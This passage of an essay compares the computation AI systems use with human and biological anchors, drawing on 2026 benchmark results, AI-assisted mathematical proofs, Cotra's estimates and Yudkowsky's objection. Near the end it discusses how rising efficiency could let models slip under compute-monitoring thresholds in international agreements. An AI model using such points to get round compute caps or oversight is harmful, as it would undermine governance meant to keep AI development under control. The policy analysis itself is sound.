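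Results on the harder ARC-AGI-2 followed a similar course. In 2024 ARC Prize expected o3 to score less than 30 per cent on it, even with a lot of computation. By July 2026 the DeepSeek model scored 61.4 per cent at four cents a puzzle. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed 85 per cent with open-source programs that run offline. The best scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

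### Ten thousand agents and 17 million lines

Some of AI's first successes in mathematics in 2026 also took a lot of computation. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

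This adds up to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. OpenAI got its answer in four days because it could run so many agents at once. If the work divided perfectly, a developer with only 100 agents would have needed a year.

A century of agent work may still be efficient compared with the time people had already put in. Twenty mathematicians working on nothing else since 2000 would have put in about a million hours. Nobody knows the real total, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's. The 88 hours may also leave out earlier work by people, though this is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

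Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and released it in November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines, about 220 times shorter, appeared five days later. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes computer checks that confirmed both.

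Proof length is only a loose sign of efficiency, because writing a proof out takes little computation compared with finding it. If a line of Lean is about ten tokens, the longer proof contains roughly as many tokens as o3 wrote to solve three ARC puzzles. A shorter proof may take more computation in total, since someone has to find the long one first and then look for ways to shorten it. The case is better evidence for the premise that people build promptly, because Alpöge released the first proof that worked without waiting for a tidy one.

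### Training a model and raising a child

The examples so far concern the cost of running a system rather than training one. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 1e26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

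A limit of 1e26 operations is 100 times the 1e24 that Cotra estimated for a human upbringing. Carlsmith's range for the brain would put the ratio anywhere from 1 to 10,000. Cotra's medians for her three neural-network cases were 5 to 12 orders of magnitude above Kaplan's limit, but they assumed 2020 methods, and algorithms have improved since.

The comparison depends heavily on how much algorithms have improved. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra started from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a given performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with the computation required halving every two to three years. In a December 2025 study of AI benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Over six years, Cotra's rate reduces the computation required by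 a factor of about 5, and Ho and colleagues' rate reduces it by a factor of about 47,000.

| Cotra's anchor | Median with 2020 methods | 2026, at Cotra's rate | 2026, at sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 1e27 | 2e26 | 2e22 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 2e30 | 2e26 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 6e33 | 6e29 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 2e37 | 2e33 |

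At the faster rate, the short-horizon requirement is only about twice Kaplan's limit. The lifetime requirement falls below the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so if that anchor were right, developers would have passed the requirement long ago. None of their models has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which suggests that the lifetime median was too low or that the sixfold rate doesn't apply to such small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains depend on scale, which supports the second explanation.

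Kaplan's figure shows that developers can train a model to do a good deal of skilled work with at most about a hundred times the computation of a human upbringing, which was far from obvious in 2020. It does not show that 1e26 operations are enough for a transformative model. The figure excludes the experiments from which Anthropic learned how to train its models. If a model learned from text that a larger model had written, the figure also excludes the larger model's training. The human figure has a similar gap, because it starts at birth and excludes everything that evolution had already built into the brain.

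Machines compare much worse on data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's largest model of 2024 was trained with 3.8e25 operations on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 12 trillion words. Children hear up to about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on as little text as a child encounters. Meta's model was therefore trained on more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, using about 90 times as much computation as a brain performs in 13 years. It used less than a thousandth as much computation per word as the child's brain.

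Children also learn from what they see and touch, which a word count doesn't include. And the model learned far more than any 13-year-old knows, including several languages and a fair amount of law and medicine. Even so, the difference between the two ratios is about what we would expect from the early-building argument. Text from the internet was almost free and chips were expensive, so developers had much less reason to use text efficiently.

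### Where machines already use less

By the same reasoning, AI systems might be economical with whatever is scarce. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research, where computing time often limits progress. On eight open-ended tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. They recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts.

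This is a counterexample to the idea that machines match people only by using far more of everything. It is weaker evidence about first versions, because Opus 5.5 was not the first model that could attempt such work. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Extending that trend back from October 2026 implies that the best model of December 2025 was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. The comparison also counts only the computation used to run the experiments, so a developer may be using less computation there by having the model do more thinking.

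ARC-AGI-3 provides a clearer case of a first success that was also efficient. It puts the player into a series of simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. In July 2026 the best model scored 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first system to come close to a perfect score. It scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

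The whole test cost about $19,000, which was not especially cheap. But Astra generally cost less when it reasoned harder, because it finished the games in fewer moves. The score also depended heavily on the software around the model. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, rather than its full reasoning, its best score was 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000. Letting it keep its full reasoning therefore raised the score and lowered the cost without any change to the model. There may be many such improvements left to make to a recent first version.

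### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and machines consume resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to what the other will need, so forecasters should not look for a ratio between them. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would have been absurd to predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks a forecast based on the brain's FLOP makes the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will too once they can build ships the size of the Moon.

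This criticism assumes that researchers can use insight to reach designs that evolution could never have reached by small steps. They may therefore find a way for machines to think that needs far less computation, or uses it in a completely different pattern. If the two searches lead through different designs, we can infer little about one from the resources the other used. A related criticism is that Cotra gave too much weight to larger versions of 2020 models. A new kind of algorithm could change how quickly the requirements grow with ability, as well as lower them by a constant factor.

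Cotra's defenders reply that they want an upper limit from biology, not a precise prediction. The brain shows that a certain amount of computation is enough, and engineers who have that much should not need vastly more. Suppose someone proved that human-level AI is possible with a hundred times the computation of today's largest model, but governments had banned using more than ten times. The proof should still make us expect human-level AI sooner, because what takes a hundred times as much computation today will probably take ten times as much after some years of research.

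Critics answer that this works only when the gap is small. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times more efficient, but a ten-billion-fold improvement usually requires a different kind of algorithm, to which the original estimate doesn't apply. This is a serious problem for the evolution anchor, at 1e41 FLOP, but less so for the lifetime anchor, which developers had almost reached by 2020.

Some defenders also argue that evolution's search and engineers' search are partly connected. Neural networks began as a rough imitation of neurons, and researchers have kept borrowing ideas from the brain. If engineers are partly copying evolution's design, the brain's requirements should be some evidence of what their own designs will require. This holds only to the extent that engineers do copy the brain. Deep Blue's designers did not, and how it compared with Kasparov depended almost entirely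 on what one chose to count.

The record since 2020 mostly supports Yudkowsky on this point. The medium- and long-horizon medians may still be valid upper limits, but they were too far above what developers actually used to help predict the models of 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra saw reasons to treat the cost of training a single transformative model as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, so she compromised by using it as a central estimate rather than only as a limit.

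However, a forecaster can use the early-building argument without a fixed ratio, and the argument does not assume that brains and machines work in similar ways. It implies that the ratio depends on the builder's budget, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio for chess positions, words and watts.

### Budgets and forecasts

OpenAI's o3 runs show how the cost of the first system to reach a goal, relative to a person's, depends on the developer's budget. The larger run cost about $456,000 for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's public leaderboard allowed $10,000, or $100 per puzzle, and o3 scored 75.7 per cent within that limit. If every developer had been held to the limit, the first system to pass 85 per cent would have come later, but it would have cost at most 20 times as much as a person, instead of the larger run's 900 times.

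To estimate how inefficient the first AI system to do a certain job will be, a forecaster should ask how much the richest interested buyer would pay for the job. A laboratory willing to spend a thousand times a mathematician's salary to be first with a famous proof can succeed with a system that costs a thousand times as much as a mathematician. A firm that wants to replace its accountants has to wait until the system costs no more than they do, though it may end up using the same model as the laboratory a year or two later.

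The training budget can also be the wrong one to look at. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. At the 2020 price she used, $1 per 1e17 FLOP, that would buy exactly the 1e26 operations of Kaplan's limit, and chips have become cheaper since. Leading developers could therefore afford larger runs, but they also had to pay for experiments and for running their models. For a hard problem such as Navier–Stokes, the relevant budget may be the one for running thousands of copies of a model, which Cotra's training formula does not include.

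If algorithms improve quickly, a mistake about the penalty shifts the forecast date less. Cotra's tenfold penalty for the brain raised her training requirement about a hundredfold. With hardware and spending held fixed, better algorithms would take about 17 years to offset that increase at the rate she assumed, but only about two and a half years if they improved sixfold a year. At the faster rate, much of the disagreement over whether machines are one or two orders of magnitude worse than evolution would amount to a few years' difference in the date.

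Fast progress also makes it harder to control AI by limiting computation. backslashN worries that Kaplan's figure is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need less computation than the monitors can detect. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer who kept to a cap of 1e26 operations could after three years train a model that would take about 2e28 operations today.

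Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Such a limit applies to what the model can do, so it would not loosen automatically as algorithms improved. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning.
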